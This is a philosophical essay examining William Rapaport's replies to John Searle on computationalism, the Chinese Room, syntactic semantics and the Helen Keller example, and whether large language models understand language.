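Rapaport was more cautious about the planets in his 2018 survey, where he leaves open whether the solar system computes Kepler's laws. He points out that a computable theory may describe something that doesn't itself come about by computing. He also suggests, more modestly, that the brain's being some kind of computer may be the best available explanation of how it could work with rules and representations. This argument would not apply to stomachs, and it could turn out to be wrong because it depends on the evidence.

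In 2017, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski defended the stronger claim that the brain is a computer, in the same newsletter that had published Rapaport's reply ten years earlier. He can accept that everything computes something, as long as different things compute in different ways and the brain's way is special. Calling the brain a computer becomes empty only if everything computes everything at once, as in Searle's example of the wall. To avoid this, Miłkowski would hold computational models to the same standards as other causal models in science. A contrived interpretation of a wall would be enormously complicated and predict nothing that physics doesn't already predict, so a scientist would reject it as overfitted. This standard improves on Rapaport's appeal to inputs and outputs because it requires the model to match the causes at work inside the system.

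### What does a program explain?

Searle typed his speech on a word processor, which he says simulates a typewriter better than any AI program simulates the brain. Nobody concludes from this that typewriters work by running word-processing software. Likewise, he argues, a pattern shared by a brain and a computer simulation can't explain how the brain works "as a physical system".

Rapaport replies, "Of course not." He says that thinking so would confuse an implementation with the abstract thing it implements. He attributes their disagreement to different but complementary interests. Searle wants to know how the human brain works, while Rapaport wants to know what the brain does and how anything could do it.

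The diagnosis has some merit. We can learn from a word processor what a typewriter does, which is to turn keystrokes into lines of text, and that a very different machine can do it too. But the diagnosis doesn't fit what Rapaport says about nails and vision a few lines earlier, where he defends computational accounts as testable theories of how a system "might be performing the task" and asks what more any scientific theory could give us. If these accounts are theories of how the brain performs its tasks, he and Searle disagree about the same subject. If they only describe what the brain does, Searle can accept them and repeat that they don't explain how it produces thought.

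Another of Searle's examples helps Rapaport more than Searle intends. Searle cites a 1959 study of the frog's visual system as an explanation that needed only anatomy and physiology, with no mention of programs. The passage he quotes describes a nerve fiber that starts firing when a sharp edge moves into its field of view and stops there, whatever the edge's shape and whether it is lighter or darker than the background. This passage describes inputs and outputs, so it is the sort of account that Rapaport calls functional, even though it isn't a program.

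Searle's third difficulty is that syntax has no causal powers, so a running program can do nothing beyond what the hardware does. Yet we say that pressing a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi rather than emacs. Searle compares this to saying that a book begins with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. The explanation works because we know that the text has an author, but nobody wrote a program for the brain.

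Rapaport says very little in response. He writes that "all levels exist" and do the same thing in different ways. Elsewhere he writes that an algorithm, or better, a process, causes a physical device to behave as it does. But by "process" he means something physical, so Searle can agree that it has effects and still doubt that the program explains anything once we know the physics.

Hayes's comparison with the loom suggests a better reply. If we change only the pattern of holes in the cards, the loom weaves different cloth. The cards are physical, but the difference in the cloth comes from their pattern. Similarly, replacing vi with emacs in a machine's memory changes what a key does, regardless of what anyone thinks about the machine.

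The same reply may not work for the brain, which may have nothing like replaceable cards. Miłkowski points out that a computer needn't have software. A logic gate computes, but nobody loads a program into it. This defends his claim that the brain is a computer against the objection that brains have no software, but he has to give up the clearest case of a program that causes something. He would have to say that the brain's wiring is the cause, and show that describing it as computing adds something to describing it as wiring. The multiplying machines suggest that it can, since we can predict the delay from "it adds sixes" even in machines made of quite different parts.

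### Information and the oncoming car

Searle expects his opponents to say that the brain differs from storms and typewriters because it processes information. He answers that a computer processes information only because someone encodes it in voltages and someone interprets the result after the machine has gone through its electrical stages. He says that in the brain nothing relevant depends on an observer, and the details of the biology matter "desperately".

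Rapaport objects that no outside person has to encode the input, because a computer can take it directly from the world. He had worked with the computer scientist Rohini Srihari on programs that used captions to identify faces in newspaper photographs. Hayes explains how one kind of digital camera does the encoding. Light builds up an electrical charge, the charge leaks away at a fixed rate, and the camera counts clock ticks until it is gone. Physics ensures that brighter light gives a higher count. Searle could reply that engineers designed the camera so that its counts would stand for brightness. But they did so only once, and the count varies with the light without anyone having to interpret each picture.

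No one has to interpret the output, either. Rapaport suggests an experiment with two programs, Cassie and Oscar, built with software that his Buffalo colleague Stuart Shapiro developed for representing and reasoning with knowledge. Cassie would tell Oscar a story and then ask him questions about it, with no human involved. This would show that a conversation can go on without a human audience, but it wouldn't settle what the words mean, because the programs would carry on exactly as before if we reinterpreted every word they use.

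Searle's own example shows why output in the form of action is harder for him to dismiss. He imagines seeing a car come toward him. He says a standard computational model of vision would take in information about the pattern on his retina and eventually print the sentence "There is a car coming toward me". In the brain, a series of electrochemical reactions produces a visual experience.

Rapaport finds this description of the model "astounding". He asks why the input should be information on the retina rather than things in the world, and says that vision systems hardly ever produce sentences. If a car is approaching, the right output is to get out of the way. Whether a robot avoids the car is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on how anyone labels its voltages, though this doesn't prove that the robot computes.

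Rapaport says the biological details matter to whether something is a human brain, so they matter only to the implementation. He also thinks Searle's contrast between brains and computers is unfair, since computers also work as they do independently of us.

### What about the experience?

Searle cares most about the experience of seeing the car, which is different from getting out of its way. Rapaport recognizes this. A vision system must process an image before it can act on it, and he asks whether that processing feels like anything. He answers "Who knows?" and adds that he faces the same question about other people.

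Rapaport concedes that a physical theory of sensation may be possible and may not be computational. He suggests that a computational theory of pain or vision might always leave a place for some sensation without specifying what the sensation is. Feelings would then be implementation details. He thinks a creature might be in pain, and know it, without the usual sensation, just as a chemical test can detect a substance by its odor without smelling anything.

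If so, the computational account leaves out what Searle asked it to explain. That doesn't refute Rapaport, who never claimed that all of the brain's activity was computational. But he also suggests that some "mental" phenomena may be "not really mental (or computational) after all", which is harder to reconcile with his appeal to research. If we could take an experience off the list of mental phenomena whenever it turned out not to be computational, nothing could count as evidence against the claim that mental processes are computational. The claim remains an empirical hypothesis only if he can't shorten the list in this way.

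Miłkowski concedes less, saying that virtually all current theories of consciousness are computational. His examples include Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which is doubtful because that theory ties consciousness to a system's physical organization, not to the program it runs. He is more persuasive when he answers Searle's claim that consciousness is biological. People have built computers out of DNA, so something biological can be a computer, and Searle never says which of the brain's biological powers make it conscious.

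## How do the replies depend on Rapaport's computationalism?

Rapaport can treat feelings as implementation details because he thinks the rest of the mind is computable. His replies to Searle about programs, meaning and simulation depend on the same view, some more than others.

### A program that never runs

Searle says that minds have contents and programs don't, and Rapaport replies that Searle should have asked about a process, which is a running program. His reason, which has nothing to do with meaning, is that a mind's program would have no contents until something ran it, just as a printed chess program plays no chess.

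The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer the Chinese Room argument. The man in the room is executing the program, so Searle was already talking about a process. *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down* (Bozşahin 2018) quotes a later essay in which Searle explicitly applies his claim to "the implemented computer program". Rapaport still has to explain how a process gets its contents.

Rapaport first asks what "content" means. It might be something internal, so that a mind has content if its concepts are linked, some working like words and others like records of what the person has perceived. Such links are syntactic, and a program can have them. Or "content" might be a relation to something outside the mind. Rapaport says programs have that too, because they take input. When he types "2", the keystroke sets a switch in the computer, which the program interprets as the number 2. He concludes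 that Searle's argument fails on either meaning.

But Searle claimed that minds have *intrinsic* content. He can grant that typing "2" sets a switch and reply that the switch stands for the number only because engineers decided what the key would do. The digital camera that Hayes describes would have been a better example, but Searle could still deny that a causal link to the world amounts to understanding. Rapaport therefore relies mostly on internal content, the subject of his theory of syntactic semantics.

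### Cassie and Oscar

Rapaport accepts that syntax and semantics are different by definition. His claim is that the meanings a thinker works with are inside the thinker, along with the symbols. Rapaport (2018), in *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*, states the theory as three principles:

1. A thinker has direct access only to internal representatives of things, never to the things themselves.
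2. It follows that words, their meanings and the relations between them are all syntactic.
3. We understand one thing in terms of another that we already understand, and the chain ends with something we understand in terms of itself.

Rapaport supports the second principle with elementary set theory. Let SYN be a set of symbols and SEM a set of meanings. The syntax of SYN is the relations among its members. Semantic relations run from SYN to SEM, so they are not relations within either set. If we combine the sets into U = SYN ∪ SEM, the semantic relations become relations among the members of U, and so part of its syntax.

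Anyone can combine two sets this way, even a set of words and a set of live rabbits, so the mathematics alone proves little. The argument depends mainly on the first principle, which puts a thinker's words and meanings in the same place.

Rapaport's main example is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into one of her hands while water ran over the other, and Keller realized that the finger movements named the water. Rapaport points out that no water entered her brain. The spelling made some neurons fire and the water made others fire, and she understood the word by connecting the two patterns. He counts this connection as syntactic because both patterns belong to one system, although the pattern for water serves as the word's meaning.

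Rapaport says the same about understanding other people. Suppose Cassie, one of the two programs in his storytelling experiment, uses the word "rabbit", and Oscar, the other, tries to work out what she means. Oscar seems to need a connection between her concept and rabbits, but his memory contains neither her concept nor actual rabbits. He can only match his representation of her concept with his representation of rabbits.

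This is a plausible account of how Oscar finds out what Cassie means, but it may not tell us what makes her word mean rabbits. If Oscar has two photographs and wants to know whether they show the same man, he can only compare one picture with the other. But each is a picture of a man because a man stood in front of the camera, and that isn't a relation between pictures. Rapaport grants that there are causal links of this kind, since real water made Keller's neurons fire, but he says they have no bearing on how she interpreted the word. If Searle wants to know what makes a thought a thought about water, those links are an obvious place to look.

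### Must an implementation have an interpreter?

Rapaport also uses correspondence between two domains to explain how a program relates to the machine that runs it. In logic, a structure that satisfies a set of axioms is a model, or semantic interpretation, of them. Rapaport says a physical process is a semantic interpretation of an algorithm in the same sense. The waiter who sets down a fourth mug is a model of the machine that adds one. The correspondence also holds in the other direction, since a programmer can take an arrangement of bits to stand for a list or a number.

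If the mind is an algorithm that the brain implements, mind and brain are very different kinds of thing, but they interact. Rapaport calls this "good old-fashioned Cartesian dualism", a play on "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", John Haugeland's name for AI that reasons with explicit symbols. Rapaport argues that the algorithm causes the machine to behave as it does, so mind and brain don't merely run in parallel. The machine can also change the program, for example when a conversation adds to what a system knows. He concludes that dualism is "at least plausible".

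Rapaport's view is far from Descartes's dualism. If the cause is the physical process, as Rapaport prefers to say, then one physical thing is acting on another. Descartes also believed that a mind could think without a body, whereas Rapaport insists in his answer about programs that an algorithm doesn't think unless something runs it.

Rapaport's choice of the word "interpretation" seems to help Searle, who says that nothing computes until somebody interprets it. But Rapaport can answer that a correspondence may hold without anyone noticing it. In many climates, a tree adds one ring to its trunk each year, whether or not anyone counts the rings. A machine's states can likewise match the steps of an algorithm before anyone compares them. Rapaport suggests this answer in the 2007 draft when he says that to discover that something is a computer is to *find* correspondences between it and an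 abstraction.

Rapaport's later account of semantics makes the answer harder to give. In *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, a commentary on a book by Ray Turner, Rapaport (2019) describes semantics as the study of relations between two domains when we mean to understand one in terms of the other. We use the domain we already understand better to interpret the other, so interpretation does require somebody. Rapaport would have to say that implementation is just the correspondence, and that interpretation begins when someone uses it to understand something. He would have to give up his claim that "implementation is semantic interpretation", but could keep his case against Searle. He would still have to say which correspondences count as implementations, because a contrived code can match a wall to a program.

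### Weather and brains

Rapaport calls it arguable that simulated weather isn't weather, but he relies mainly on the claim that what a simulated brain does may still be mental. He says that brains and their behavior are "special cases" but doesn't explain why.

A simulated storm doesn't get anything wet, but a simulated adding machine produces real sums, and a simulated chess player can beat you at chess. These examples suggest that a simulation, which copies a pattern, produces the real thing whenever the pattern is all that matters. Searle and Rapaport disagree about whether thinking is more like adding or more like raining. Rapaport is therefore right that the weather example proves nothing about minds, but his reply gives no reason to think that a simulated brain has a mind unless we already accept computationalism.

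Rapaport's view of incomplete simulations also depends on his computationalism. If a simulation's effects are indistinguishable from a human's, he counts whatever is missing as an implementation detail. He argues similarly in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) against Landgrebe and Smith, who claim that AI with general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human "neurocognitive system". He replies that they show such a model to be impossible only in practice, with current mathematics, and that a perfect model may not be necessary. That is a good reply if the aim is a machine that behaves intelligently. But Searle, who thinks the biology matters, would say that the missing details might be the ones that produce a mind.

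### Ford: has Rapaport changed the subject?

In 2006 Rapaport argued that Helen Keller had escaped from a Chinese Room through syntactic semantics. The philosopher Jason Ford replied in *Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room* that Searle and Rapaport mean different things by "syntax" and "semantics". Ford says that Rapaport gives up the idea that syntax is independent of meaning when he puts meanings into the same set as symbols, so his claim that syntax is sufficient for semantics doesn't contradict Searle.

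Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, replies that combining the sets changes only our perspective. The relations among words, among concepts, and between words and concepts all remain. He regards Searle's definitions as special cases of his own. For example, we can explain why "lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms by pointing to a shared meaning, but we can also observe, without mentioning meanings, that either word can replace the other in ordinary sentences.

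If by "semantics" Searle means relations to things as they are outside anyone's mind, Rapaport concedes that syntax isn't sufficient for it, "but neither is anything else". He says people have no access to such meanings either, so people and computers are "in the same boat". This largely confirms Ford's diagnosis, since Searle's slogan and Rapaport's can both be true. Searle and Rapaport still disagree about whether people can have any understanding beyond the internal kind. Rapaport says they can't, because they have no access to anything further. As with the photographs, though, a relation to the world might help make a thought what it is even if the thinker can't inspect it.

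Ford also objects that the man in the room receives only Chinese characters so, unlike Keller, he never has a chance to connect them with experiences. Rapaport answers that the man should have that chance. He denies that anyone could learn everything about hamburgers just by reading, and says that the input must include sights, smells and so on. This is the Robot Reply, a 1980 answer to Searle that puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs.

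Ford is right that this isn't Searle's original room, but Searle had discussed the robot too. He imagined that the camera's signals would reach the man as more Chinese characters, so the man would understand no more than before. Rapaport objects that cameras don't deliver sentences, and repeats his 2007 complaint about Searle's example of the oncoming car. He admits the signals would still be formal symbols, but says neuron firings are too.

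Finally, Ford argues that sensors help only if they give the computer experiences that are meaningful before any program works on them. Rapaport asks where that meaning would come from. If it comes from other meaningful experiences, we have to ask where theirs comes from too. If it comes from biology, he thinks Searle's account is circular or empty, because Searle describes the brain's relevant powers only as those that produce understanding and the like.

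Selmer Bringsjord argued in the American Philosophical Association's newsletter in 2018 that semantics doesn't reduce to syntax because our understanding is bound up with subjective understanding. This gives Ford's side a possible source of meaning besides biology, but it doesn't explain how an experience gives a word its meaning.

### Bozşahin: where does the translating stop?

Bozşahin, a cognitive scientist, objects that computers can't be syntactic "all the way down". A compiler translates a program into simpler instructions, but translation has to stop at instructions the machine simply carries out, such as a Turing machine's "move right". Bozşahin calls these primitives semantic because they produce actions and aren't translated further.

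Rapaport also applies this to Keller. He asks how she knew that the water was the meaning if the spelling and the water both reached her as formal symbols. He answers that both were syntax for her and differed only in their roles. She already understood water from experience, so she could use it to understand the word. The roles can also be reversed. Rapaport grew up in New York City and didn't see a real rabbit until much later, so the word "rabbit" and pictures of rabbits were his "content".

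This answers the question about Keller but not the one about instructions. Bozşahin asks what makes a machine run, which is a different question from Rapaport's about what makes a thinker understand. "Move right" needs no further translation because the machine just moves, but it doesn't follow that the instruction means anything to the machine.

Rapaport comes closer to the point in his commentary on Turner. He recalls following an assistant's instructions to enter numbers in two cells of a spreadsheet and then click on both cells to fill a third, without knowing that he was adding. He says he was using only an "internal" meaning, which a computer can have too, since it requires only the ability to execute the instructions.

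But an ability to execute instructions isn't a relation among symbols, so it counts as syntax only if we extend the word, as Rapaport does, to relations among the parts of any system. On the usual definition, Bozşahin is right about computers, and Rapaport could admit this without changing his account of understanding.

Bozşahin's primitives also help with Searle's wall example. Bozşahin says a wall could run WordStar if it contained something that executed the program's instructions, but then it would be a computer made of bricks. Rapaport's 2018 reply is less convincing. He allows that the wall's molecules might be carrying out the algorithm underlying WordStar, but says the wall isn't running WordStar because nobody can type into it. At best, he says, it is like a copy open on a computer with no keyboard or monitor. But by the standard he applied to his unused copy of vi in 2007, such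 a copy would still be WordStar.

### Language models

A large language model learns from relations among symbols, by predicting the next word or piece of a word in enormous amounts of text. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, says that these models "operate syntactically, not semantically". Searle would mean by this that they understand nothing. But Rapaport uses "semantics" here only for relations to the outside world, and on his theory understanding doesn't consist in those relations.

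Rapaport nevertheless finds it "not at all clear" that language models understand language. In 2019 he wrote that "certainly current computers don't understand", though he thought a suitably programmed one could. By 2025 he was more open to the possibility that current ones do. Critics call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Rapaport replies that we could equally call a brain a system for firing neurons. Almost everyone agrees that neuron firings yield meaning, so he asks whether stochastic parroting could too.

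His theory doesn't settle the matter, because his examples support different answers. Keller needed the water as well as the spelling, and Rapaport told Ford that reading wouldn't be enough to learn everything about hamburgers. By that standard, a model that has only received text has no equivalent of the water, and one that also processes images is better placed. But Rapaport also describes a program with no camera that read about a "brachet" in a medieval romance. From the text and general knowledge, such as that only hounds bay, it worked out that a brachet is a small white hound that can bite and hunt. He also quotes his 1988 statement that a causal link to the world isn't necessary for understanding language. Under his theory, relations among symbols are enough for understanding, but the theory doesn't specify which relations are needed, or how many.

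Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, draws a bolder conclusion from the theory, that language models do understand. He calls it a "myth" that words must be grounded in what they refer to. Following Rapaport, he says that pointing at a cat connects the word only with our internal representation of a cat. That may be so, but it doesn't show that a model can do without such a representation. Keller's sensation of water was internal too, and she couldn't have understood the word without it.

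Havlík also denies that pure syntax exists. Even Morse code requires a difference between dots and dashes, and he counts the ability to tell them apart as "minimal semantic content". But a vending machine can tell coins apart, and we wouldn't usually say that the coins mean anything to it. Havlík treats the success of neural networks as evidence against Searle as well. But Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers would be as good as a native speaker's, so good answers can't refute him.

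Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, describes language models as producing humanlike behavior by exploiting statistics about which words occur together. Rapaport cites Titus for an "important argument" that current models lack semantic understanding. He can accept this argument without deciding whether they have syntactic understanding, since statistics about words are relations among symbols.

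For practical purposes, Rapaport thinks that whether we take a language model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. In discussing Turing's test, he even writes that intelligence "is in the eye of the beholding judge". He adds that something in the system must cause the judge's response, but that it needn't be intelligence. This is close to Searle's 1990 claim about computation, which Rapaport spent much of his reply arguing against. If a mind is a process, as he argued in that reply, whether a language model has a mind shouldn't depend on who is judging.
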